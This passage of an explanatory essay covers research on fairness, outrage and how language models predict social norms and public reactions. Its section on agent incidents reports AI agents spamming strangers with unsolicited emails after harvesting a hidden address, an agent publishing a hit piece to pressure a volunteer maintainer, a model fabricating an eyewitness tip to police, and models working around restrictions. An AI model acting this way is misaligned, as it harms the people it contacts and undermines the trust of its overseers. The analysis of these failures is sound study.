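People also refuse less often when refusing cannot change the outcome. Werner Güth, Nadège Marchand and Jean-Louis Rullière had several responders compete for one proposer's offer. By the fifth and last round, 71% of the responders would accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15%. Fehr and Schmidt argue that if even one competitor will accept any offer, the others cannot prevent an unequal outcome by refusing, and would only give up their own chance of a share.

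Responders who dislike inequality therefore behave like selfish ones when they compete with each other. A machine that learned only from such a market would predict that people don't mind a bad deal, and it would be badly wrong once people found a way to refuse together, as Boston's families did.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for how an unequal outcome came about. Falk describes a game in which two players decide in turn how much to contribute to a shared good, and only the larger contribution counts. If the first player contributes nothing, the second earns the most by paying for four units, which leaves the first with 3.70 and the second with 0.42. With an α of 1, the second player would value that outcome at 0.42 − 3.28 = −2.86 and would prefer to contribute nothing, leaving both with zero.

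Yet in an experiment by Vesna Prasnikar and Alvin Roth, players settled on this unequal outcome even though they could see both payoffs. The second player gets about a tenth of the total, a share that responders in the ultimatum game nearly always refuse. Falk attributes the difference to intentions.

*Why social preferences matter* separates inequity aversion from reciprocity, the tendency to answer friendly or hostile acts in kind even with nothing to gain. Fehr and Schmidt accepted in 1999 that intentions matter but left them out of their model to keep the mathematics manageable. The dispute has continued, and a handbook chapter by Fehr and Schmidt (2006) has separate sections on whether people want revenge or less inequality, and on whether they care more about equality or efficiency. If reciprocity is the stronger motive, a machine must represent what people will think the decision-maker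 meant by a choice, including what else the decision-maker could have chosen.

The formula also uses an even split as the standard of fairness. That suits laboratory experiments in which strangers receive money they did nothing to earn. When Güth and Tietz auctioned the two roles, people paid about twice as much to be the proposer as to be the responder. Güth and Kocher report that even splits almost disappeared and offers clustered around a third. Proposers who won their role in a quiz were also less inclined to share equally. A machine needs information about how people got their positions, because that affects the share they think they deserve.

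The formula also fails to predict how much people give in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot refuse. It predicts that people will give either half or nothing, but in one study about 60% gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt can fix this by assuming that each extra coin people have over the other player bothers them more than the last one, but that makes the formula harder to estimate.

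Populations also differ in how readily they reject low offers. Roth and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Tokyo and Jerusalem. In the first round, the most common offer in all four cities was half the money. By the tenth round it was still half in Pittsburgh and Ljubljana, but had fallen to 40% in Jerusalem and to 40% or 45% in Tokyo. Responders in Jerusalem were the most willing to accept a low offer, and proposers there had apparently learned this.

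The differences are larger among small-scale societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game with farmers, herders and foragers. In their results, which Falk lists, some groups made almost the same offers but responded to them very differently.

| Group | Country | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (small camp) | Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 |
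| Tsimané | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |

These samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between none of 70 and 10 of 25. An α estimated from American students would have predicted one of those two groups badly. Güth and Kocher write that even within a single population, researchers cannot predict an individual's behavior from observable characteristics. A machine might be able to forecast how many people will refuse an offer, but probably not which ones.

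### Fair prices and the status quo

A shopper rarely knows how much profit a shop makes, so she can't compare payoffs as players in a laboratory do. Kahneman and colleagues argue that she compares the new price with a reference transaction, usually the last price she paid or the going rate. Customers feel entitled to those terms, and they accept that the firm is entitled to its usual profit. In their view, the firm may protect its profit when its costs rise, but it may not increase it by making customers worse off than they were under those terms.

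The snow-shovel price increase that 82% of people called unfair was from $15 to $20, so the customer lost $5 and the store gained $5. If the wholesale price had also risen by $5, the customer would have lost just as much but the store would have gained nothing. People mostly accept increases of that kind. In another question, 79% accepted a grocer charging 30 cents more for lettuce that had cost him 30 cents more. Three quarters even accepted a landlord passing on higher costs to a tenant who would have to move out as a result.

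The shovel and lettuce cases might look identical to a pricing program that records only prices and sales. To tell them apart, it would have to represent the previous price, the reason for the change and who gains from it. Who gains can matter a great deal. When a shop auctioned its last popular doll before Christmas, 74% of respondents called the auction unfair, but only 21% did when the proceeds went to UNICEF.

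People's objections also depend on loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more keenly than equal gains. Kahneman and colleagues described the same change in two ways and put each version to a different group:

| Change | Called it unfair |
|---|---|
| A dealer adds $200 to a car's list price during a shortage | 71% |
| The dealer ends a $200 discount instead | 42% |
| A company cuts wages by 10% | 61% |
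| The company ends a 10% bonus instead | 20% |

The money is the same within each pair, but people see a price above the list price as a loss, and many see the end of a discount as losing something extra. Inflation has a similar effect. A 7% pay cut with no inflation seemed unfair to 62% of respondents, while only 22% objected to a 5% raise with 12% inflation, although both leave workers about 7% poorer.

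Loss aversion can make an efficient plan unpopular. Suppose a plan is worth $150 to one group and costs a second group $100. An optimiser that adds up the dollars records a gain of $50. If people feel losses twice as strongly as gains, the same plan scores 150 − 200 = −50. The factor of two is illustrative, but any factor above 1.5 makes the total negative.

People judge fairness against the status quo in a particular relationship, such as what an employer already pays a current employee. When unemployment had risen and other shops were paying $7 an hour, 83% of respondents thought it unfair for a photocopying shop to cut its employee's wage from $9 to $7, but only 27% thought it unfair to pay a replacement $7 after the employee left. A machine that stored a single "fair wage" for the job would misjudge one of these cases.

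People can care less about the size of a price increase than about the kind of act it is. They objected to a grocery chain that charged more in a town where it had no competitors, and about as many objected to prices 5% higher as to prices 15% higher. Fehr and Schmidt's formula would predict more resentment at the higher prices.

All these answers came from telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985, with about 100 to 200 people per question. Kahneman and colleagues expected the general pattern to hold elsewhere but thought the detailed rules might vary. They also noted that terms that seem unfair at first can later become the reference for what is fair, so a forecast of anger that was once correct can become outdated.

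Economists disagree about how much such anger costs a seller. Fehr and Schmidt think fairness matters less in most markets for goods than in labour markets, because workers can respond to low pay by working less hard, while customers have no equivalent response. But 68% of the people Kahneman and colleagues surveyed said they would go to a pharmacy five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. If half of them did so, the nearer pharmacy would lose about a third of its customers. However, this was a telephone survey, and fewer people might actually make the longer trip than said they would.

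### When payment lowers acceptance

Offering people compensation for a loss can make them less willing to accept it. In a study reported in 1997, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, and about 51% said yes. When the question included an offer of compensation, only about 25% did.

The usual explanation is that money "crowds out" other motives. Suppose a resident puts the burden of the site at 10 and feels a civic duty worth 12 to accept it. Without payment, she agrees, with a net benefit of 2. A program that treats money as one more benefit would predict that a payment worth 5 makes her more willing, because it raises her net benefit to 7. But if the payment makes her see acceptance as a sale instead of a civic duty, the 12 disappears. She then weighs only the 5 against the burden of 10, so she refuses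 and will now agree only for more than 10.

Residents might also take a large payment as a sign that the site is dangerous. Better evidence of safety could ease that suspicion but would not restore a lost sense of duty. Under either explanation, a machine would have to represent how an offer changes the way residents understand the request.

Howard Kunreuther and Douglas Easterling found a similar pattern in Nevada in 1990. The Swiss result concerns what people said they would do, but researchers have also found crowding out in paid work. *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding Out of Nonmonetary Motives* tested the same workers under different incentives and found crowding out even when the incentives were strong. A minority of workers said the pay increased their motivation. Strong incentives still tend to raise output overall, so payment can work despite crowding out. The result depends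 on the sum, the task and the mix of people.

Withdrawing a payment that has failed may not undo the harm it did. *The Price of a Price* (Janssen and Mendys-Kamphorst, 2004) presents a mathematical model in which altruists and egoists all care about social approval. In this model, introducing a payment can reduce the number of people who contribute, and withdrawing it does not restore the norm of contributing and may reduce contributions further. The result is theoretical, but it identifies a danger for any system that learns by trial and error. Such a system would need to represent past offers as well as the current one, because a community that has been offered money may not respond as it did before.

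### Forbidden trade-offs

Some people object to putting any price on certain things. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a value sacred when a moral community treats it as too important to trade for ordinary goods such as money. In their first experiment, student political activists judged routine purchases, such as paying for house cleaning, and forbidden ones, such as buying votes, human organs or the right to adopt a child. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the forbidden ones.

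The boundary between routine and forbidden purchases varied with politics. Libertarians hardly minded the forbidden purchases, while socialists took more offence than the other groups even at routine ones. The libertarian group had only 12 members, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a machine can't use one list of sacred values for everyone.

In the second experiment, 228 people judged a hospital director. In one version, he could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or spend the money on equipment and salaries. In the other, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only available liver. Some participants read that he decided quickly, and others that he agonised over the choice.

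When a hospital director had to choose between saving a boy, Johnny, and spending the money on the hospital's other needs, long deliberation made people angrier. Outrage averaged 1.51 if he quickly chose to save Johnny, about 3.4 if he did so after long thought, and 5.71 if he thought for a long time and then chose the other needs. The effect reversed when the choice was between two boys, which Tetlock and colleagues call a tragic trade-off. Outrage then averaged 4.37 after a quick decision and 3.18 after a slow one.

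An optimiser that gives one weight to dollars and another to lives saved makes the comparison that people forbid, because the ratio of the weights is a price for a life. Designers can avoid this by making the sacred value a constraint, such as "treat every child who can be saved". The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* observes that people use sacred values in much the same way, as rules for action that spare them from weighing trade-offs. But a hospital with a fixed budget may be unable to meet such a constraint for every patient, and it then has to choose whom to treat.

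People's choices may also be less absolute than their words, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a forbidden trade-off when someone presents it as routine or tragic. The hospital director could say that the $1 million pays for equipment that keeps other children alive. This gives people a good reason to judge his decision differently if it is true, but merely disguises the same choice if it is false. A machine that predicts outrage from the wording alone would give the true and the false version the same score, so the machine also has to represent what the money would buy.

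## What AI models know about social norms, and how they act on it

To avoid provoking outrage, a machine has to know which rules people expect one another to follow. Early attempts to teach norms to language models relied on people writing the rules down. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Maxwell Forbes and colleagues paid online workers to write roughly 292,000 rules of thumb for everyday situations, many of them taken from advice forums. One rule was that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning.

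The Allen Institute for AI combined these rules with other collections to train Delphi, a model that gave a moral verdict on any act a user typed in. Its training data held about 1.7 million human judgements. Delphi could make some fine distinctions. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and killing one to please your child as wrong. But soon after the institute put it online in October 2021, users got it to answer that they should commit genocide if it made everybody happy. It also rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman.

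The genocide answer suggests that Delphi had learned which phrases usually go with approval. Most acts that people describe as making everybody happy are harmless, and few of the workers would have thought to write a rule about genocide. The other answer probably reflects prejudice in the model's training text. Delphi's developers added warnings and updated the model, but nobody can write a correction for every sentence a user might type.

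*NormBank* (2023), by Caleb Ziems and colleagues, contains roughly 155,000 norms that specify the setting, the people's roles and other conditions under which a behaviour is expected, acceptable or unexpected. For instance, a customer may drink wine in a restaurant, but the waiter serving her may not. This approach is closer to Bicchieri's account, in which expectations depend on the type of situation, but someone still has to list the situations.

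### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

General-purpose language models have learned a great deal about norms without any such list. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing, cursing and chewing gum, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 Americans each rated 50 of them on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

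The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating that American respondents would give each scenario. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. They scored both the model and the people by mean absolute error, the average distance between their answers and the group's average ratings. If two scenarios both average 5 and someone answers 6 and 3, she is off by 1 and 2, so her error is 1.5.

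GPT-4.5 had a lower error than all 555 participants. Participants could only answer in whole numbers, so the researchers also rounded the model's estimates, and it still had a lower error than 553 of them. In August 2025, the researchers repeated the test with three newer models.

| Model | People beaten | People beaten after rounding | Error | Error after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
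| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

GPT-5's estimates tracked the differences between scenarios best, accounting for 91% of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 89% for GPT-4.5. But they were further from the true averages than GPT-4.5's. A program that picks the least offensive of three plans only has to rank them correctly, while one that must keep every plan above a minimum rating also needs accurate ratings.

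The models made some large mistakes. The table below shows how far each model was from the human average in six of GPT-4.5's ten worst scenarios. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | Human average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
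| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | +3.22 | +1.14 | +3.30 | +1.97 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

Strimling and colleagues suspect that people took "read in church" to mean reading hymns or scripture, while three of the models interpreted it as reading a book instead of following the service. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Films and novels may show plenty of kissing at the movies without showing that it annoys the person in the next seat. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are guesses. If the guesses are right, the models have learned the norms but misidentify the situations they apply to.

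### Whether the comparison with people is fair

The models estimated the group's average rating, while each person gave her own view. Suppose ten people rate crying on a bus, and five answer 3 and five answer 7. The average is 5, so each person is off by 2, and a model that answers 5 beats all ten. Yet any of the ten might have said 5 if asked what the group thought.

Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of a shared standard, not a statement of personal taste. This is partly convincing, since a man who hates dancing can still rate dancing in a bar as perfectly appropriate. But people's own views can differ greatly from their estimates of other people's views, as with the landlords who misjudged one another. The researchers propose a direct test in which people also predict the average. The models predict average opinion very well, but until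 someone runs that test, it remains open whether they do so better than people who are trying to predict it.

The models' errors are also too large to be explained by chance variation in the ratings alone. The average ratings had a typical standard error of 0.32, so even a perfect predictor would have missed them by about a quarter of a point, and GPT-4.5 missed by more than twice that much.

Asking another model is a weak check on these errors, because the models tend to make the same ones. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.60 for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging two models' estimates would shrink the typical error by about 29% if their errors were unrelated and similar in size, but by only about 11% at a correlation of 0.60. If a company had four models approve a plan, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than four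 independent approvals.

An average also hides the spread of opinion, which matters more for a contested plan than for gum on a bus.

### Norms in other countries

All the raters were American, and Strimling and colleagues warn that the models might do worse on distant cultures. *NormAd* (2025), by Abhinav Rao and colleagues, tested models on about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries, asking whether the characters' behaviour was acceptable there. The models did better on English-speaking cultures than on those of the global South. Even when the prompt included the relevant rule, the best model got 81.8% right, compared with 95.6% for people. The models were also better at confirming that a character had behaved well than at noticing a breach, which Rao and colleagues attribute partly to sycophancy, a tendency to agree. The models tested were small and are now old, so their scores are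 weak evidence about current systems, but a bias towards approval would be a serious fault in any program meant to warn of trouble.

*We Politely Insist* (2025), by Nikta Gohari Sadr and colleagues, tested stronger models on taarof, a Persian etiquette in which people often mean something other than what they say. For example, a taxi driver may refuse the fare, and the passenger should insist on paying. The study used 450 role-play scenarios. In those where taarof applied, five models responded correctly 34% to 42% of the time, compared with about 82% for native speakers. Many of the models' wrong answers were polite by the usual measures. The models did better when prompted in Persian, so part of the problem was that English prompts didn't bring out what they had learned from Persian text.

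### Inferring a mental state and using it

Taarof requires guessing what the driver wants. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know, want and feel *theory of mind*. In a classic test, someone leaves an object in one place, and another person moves it while she is away. The test-taker must then say where she will look for it. A model can pass such a test and still fail to apply the same reasoning when it matters.

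In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues tested separately whether models can infer what a person knows and whether they can use that to predict and judge the person's behaviour. In one story, a can of crisps has gone mouldy inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report it, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable. GPT-4o answered questions about what people knew correctly 95.6% of the time, but it predicted behaviour correctly only 49.5% of the time, about as well as a coin toss, and judged behaviour correctly 15.3% of the time. It would typically say that Mary didn't know about the mould and then fault her for buying the crisps.

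GPT-4o's scores on behaviour and judgement rose to 93.5% and 94.7% when the researchers only reminded it of its own answer about what Mary knew and prompted it to reason from there. OpenAI's o1-preview, a newer model that reasons at length before answering, also did much better, without this help. Current models routinely reason at length, so this gap has probably narrowed.

Two studies from 2025 tested whether models act on what they infer. In one, Matthew Riemer and colleagues had models play repeated games, such as rock, paper, scissors, against very simple partners. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, predicting what the partner will do, from "functional" theory of mind, responding well to it. A player who foresees that her opponent will choose rock again, and then plays scissors, has only the literal kind. The models often predicted their partners well but still chose poor moves.

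In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Jared Moore and colleagues had people and o1-preview try to persuade someone to support a proposal by choosing which facts to reveal. When the players already knew what the other person wanted, o1-preview did better than people, but when they had to find out by asking, people did 11% better. The model could plan around a known preference but was worse at recognising that it needed to ask.

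These are laboratory tasks with right answers. Since late 2025, several AI agents have dealt with strangers who had not agreed to take part.

### Thank-you emails from the AI Village

In the AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, language-model agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals that the organisers set in a group chat. On 22 December 2025 the organisers told ten agents to do random acts of kindness. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), they asked for as many acts as possible, for a variety of people, and recommended pursuing many directions at once. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

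The agents mostly wrote thank-you emails. Claude Haiku sent 24 on the first day and Claude Opus sent 11. By Christmas Day the total was 157 acts. AI Digest's account is a summary by a Claude model and may contain errors. It mentions one confirmed warm reply by that date, from a woman with a chair-caning business.

One of the Christmas Day emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 standard for encoding text. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how it happened. Claude Opus 4.5 got Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his code changes, a trick that can reveal addresses people have hidden on their profiles. It wrote several paragraphs of praise and sent them. After checking that a confirmation had appeared and that the count of sent emails had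 risen from 58 to 59, it recorded the act as complete without waiting to learn whether Pike appreciated it.

Pike posted that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. He was furious at the AI industry's use of resources and its effect on society, and also at being thanked by its machines. Dan Abramov, another well-known programmer, told the agents that spamming people is not kindness, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop."

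The organisers had deliberately not intervened. The AI Village blog explains that they strongly avoid doing so because they want to observe what the agents do on their own. They had an earlier warning in the two weeks described in AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, when Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most containing errors, to charities and games journalists. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, told Willison that they probably should have changed the instructions then.

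They did so on 26 December by banning unsolicited email. Soon afterwards they banned code contributions and comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. The agents complied at once. Within hours the agents had written a guide to kindness based on consent and built a prototype web form where people could ask for help.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered a speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used, volunteer-maintained library for drawing charts. The change cut the time for one operation from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, declined it because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers.

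The agent responded by searching Shambaugh's past contributions and found that he had once made a similar improvement of 25%, smaller than its own 36%. It then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and prejudice, and linked to it in the discussion of its rejected code. *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second post on the agent's blog, describes these steps under headings such as "Counterattack". Its lessons include "Research is weaponizable" and advice not to accept discrimination quietly.

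Shambaugh explains the refusal in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the affair. He had spent longer describing the task and measuring the gain than he would have needed to make the change himself, because he wanted to give a beginner a safe first contribution and some guidance. An agent cannot join the community in that way. The project also requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

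The agent's anonymous operator came forward about a week after the attack. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, blog about its work, and manage its own schedule. When the agent reported other people's comments, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instruction file called it a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The file also prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information, but allowed everything else.

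The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. Willison (2026) notes that the post looks like something such an agent might write unprompted, but that a person could easily have told it to. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that there was no agent. He found from its activity records that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in, which supports the view that it acted without direction but does not prove it.

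The operator changed very little. After hearing about the bad reception, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the attack. The agent posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects. The account had gone inactive by the time Shambaugh wrote about the operator's statement.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test run by Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the tip contained an invented eyewitness account. The model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

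The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. The police learned of it almost twelve weeks later, when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police statement pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families. Anthropic said it was modifying its training to make such behaviour less likely. Its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), adds that it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

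### Why agents break norms they can state

If asked whether it is acceptable to invent a witness statement about a murder, a current model will answer no. Several reasons could explain why that knowledge didn't affect what the agents did, and more than one may apply to the same case.

Perhaps the agents never considered whether a stranger would want their email. An agent in the AI Village starts each session with a prompt that describes its identity, tools and goal, along with recent chat and a memory file, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. None of that necessarily raises the question. The log entries that Willison published are about addresses, buttons and counts, with nothing about how Pike might react. The agents also quickly wrote a sensible guide to consent, which suggests that they knew the norm but hadn't applied it. GPT-4o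 showed the same pattern with the mouldy crisps.

This doesn't fit the matplotlib case well. The agent's instruction file included a rule against obnoxious behaviour, and Shambaugh had told it why he was closing its request. The agent also applied a real norm among programmers, that people should judge work by its quality and not by who made it. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. Its mistake was to ignore two other norms, that tasks reserved for beginners should be left to them and that one doesn't publicly shame a volunteer for rejecting a contribution. A general reminder to behave decently doesn't determine which norm should take priority.

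The agents may also have put their goal ahead of the norm. The AI Village's organisers asked for as many acts of kindness as possible, which rewards bulk email. But the organisers also said that only appreciated acts would count, and by that measure the agents had achieved almost nothing. The agents pursued the number of emails sent, which they could verify themselves, rather than the number of acts appreciated, which depended on other people's answers. The recipients' annoyance was an omitted attribute, like goodwill in the umbrella shop.

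Showing that a goal outweighed a norm requires evidence that the model considered the norm and went ahead anyway, as Claude Opus 5 did with price-fixing in the vending contest. The published records of the emails and the false tip contain no such evidence. Anthropic attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise complete a task. That describes another case in the report, in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submission. But it doesn't describe the Philadelphia tip well if, as seems likely, no restriction blocked the task.

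The matplotlib agent's conduct is the best evidence of a goal overriding a norm. An accusation of hypocrisy hurts a volunteer's reputation, and the agent's remark about weaponizable research suggests that it chose the material for that purpose. It predicted people's reactions fairly well and used the prediction to pressure the volunteer, so better theory of mind would have made the attack more effective.

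Another explanation is that the agents misjudged how the meaning of an act changes when a machine performs it. If a student had written to Pike on Christmas Day to thank him for his life's work, he would probably have been pleased. Willison argues that thanks from an AI system can't feel meaningful. A thank-you letter conveys, in part, that somebody took the trouble to write it, and an agent that sends dozens has taken no trouble over any of them. Shambaugh's refusal also depended on who was offering the code, because guidance for beginners has no benefit when it goes to a program that won't become a regular contributor.

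Models would probably get this wrong, because nearly everything people have written about manners is about people. Strimling and colleagues told the models to imagine "someone" performing each behaviour. Researchers could repeat the study with an AI agent in that role and measure how far the ratings fall, and whether models predict the fall. The norms for machines are also unsettled, as the split among Shambaugh's commenters shows. Still, inventing a witness statement would be wrong for a person too, and van Rossum might have said "Stop" to a mass mailing sent by a person.

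The operators' instructions explain much of this behavior, but not all of it. If a model has to do an example task on a page with a tip form, submitting a tip is an obvious choice, and Anthropic's test ran on live websites. The matplotlib agent's file included the line "Don't stand down", and its operator declined to be consulted. Even so, Shambaugh is struck by how tame the file is, because it contains none of the usual tricks for getting a model to misbehave. The agent could edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when that line was added, so the agent may have written it itself. Nobody told the AI Village's agents to send emails, let alone to find hidden addresses. A human assistant with the same instructions would probably have skipped the murder page and asked before writing to a hundred strangers.

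The remedies don't show which explanation is right, because a ban on unsolicited email both reminds an agent of the norm and removes the option. The agents seem to have taken the ban narrowly, because they then began preparing code contributions to other people's projects and stopped only when the organisers prohibited those too. The contributions were a more reasonable idea than the emails, since open-source projects often welcome them from strangers, but they were still work the recipients hadn't requested.

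Willison would have a human review any message to a stranger before it is sent. He also points out that taking away the agents' email accounts wouldn't have been enough, since an agent with a web browser can register for a new one. Anthropic has suspended internet access, which prevents this but also keeps the company from seeing how its models behave on real websites.

Nobody knows how common such incidents are. These three became news because they went wrong, and no one has counted the agents' messages and contributions that people welcomed or ignored. *Agents of Chaos* describes "repeated failures of social coherence" across eleven case studies of agents, but case studies don't show how often such failures occur.

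The AI Village's organisers didn't foresee the reaction any better than their agents did. Binksmith told Willison that people had responded more negatively than the team would have predicted, although he still thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. He may be right, but Pike wasn't complaining about wasted time.

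## Predicting how a population will react

GPT-4.5 could estimate how appropriate Americans, on average, find an everyday act. A school district about to publish new start times has the harder task of predicting how many families will object, how strongly they will feel, and whether they will act on their objections. The district can survey families, but surveys are slow, and Boston's had no question about how people would feel about a change. Some researchers and companies therefore question a simulated public, a set of language-model personas that stand in for real respondents.

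### From personas to a forecast

A persona is a description of the person the model should imitate. The simplest kind lists a few facts, such as age, education, income and political party. A richer kind contains a real person's answers to hundreds of survey questions, or an interview transcript. Researchers call a persona built from one real person's data a digital twin.

The details a persona needs depend on the proposal. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agents* (Xia, Horian and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 1,068 Dutch tenants to simulate answers about energy-saving renovations. Its personas include what each type of tenant hopes for and fears. One type supports renovation but worries more about a higher rent than about the disruption. Adding these hopes and fears to demographic facts made the simulated answers more accurate.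 For Boston's timetable, a parent's persona would need to include when their shift starts and who can look after the children at 1:30.

The program then sends the model one prompt for each persona, containing the description, the proposal and the permitted answers. Finally, it adds up the answers and weights each group by its share of the population:

forecast share = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ

Here wᵢ is group *i*'s share of the population and sᵢ is the share of that group's personas who object. Suppose 60% of a district's families have only young children and 40% have a teenager. If 70% of the first group's personas and 20% of the second group's object to a new timetable, the forecast is that half of all families will object (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50).

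Pollsters have long experience with choosing the weights. The new uncertainty is whether the personas answer as real people would.

### Digital twins built from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for money and took part in experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent each person's answers were.

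In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 simulates each participant. The table shows how often each method matched the participant's own answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The researchers left out each tested question and any overlapping ones from the material they gave the model.

| Method | Same answer as the participant |
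|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with survey answers and the interview | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best twins were about 92% as accurate as the participants' own second answers, but giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75% on the same measure. The twins closed about two thirds of the gap between 75% and 100%. Demographic facts alone added almost nothing to the baseline, which is a reason to be wary of simulated publics built only from them. Much shorter interviews might be enough, however, because accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript.

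In the games, which included the dictator game and other tests of generosity and trust, the twins' predictions were no more accurate than guessing the average choice for everyone, and interviews didn't help. The twins stayed too close to the choice that earns the most money. A simulated public with this fault would probably underestimate how many people turn down a profitable deal because it seems unfair.

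### Forecasting the effect of a change

A city also wants to know how much changing the plan, or the way officials explain it, would alter the reaction. Researchers can measure such effects with experiments that show different versions of something to different groups of people. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) describes the largest test of whether a model can predict the results, by Hewitt and colleagues in 2024. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the effects measured in American survey panels, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies, which the model could not have read. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters. But its forecasts were weak for field experiments, which take place in ordinary life, and for differences between groups such as men and women. Both weaknesses matter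 for a timetable that affects some families far more than others.

A high correlation means that a model ranks effects well, but it can still get their size badly wrong. Park and colleagues ran five experiments on both their participants and the twins. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.92, but the simulated effects were typically about five times too large. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, a study of foreign-policy decisions, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that simulated participants' responses shifted in the same direction as people's in all three experiments, including some in which people decided in groups. The researchers recommend using such simulations to choose what to test on real groups. A city could use one to pick two of ten possible explanations of a plan, then test those two on residents.

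Matching an existing poll does not show that a company's simulated public can predict future reactions, such as a protest. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested the link between realism and prediction with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Simulations whose answers looked more like the human answers were only slightly better at predicting the effect of an intervention, and choosing the most realistic model or prompt could even make the prediction worse. The mismatch was larger for what people did than for what they thought, apparently because the models inferred behaviour from attitudes.

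### Predicting what people think others think

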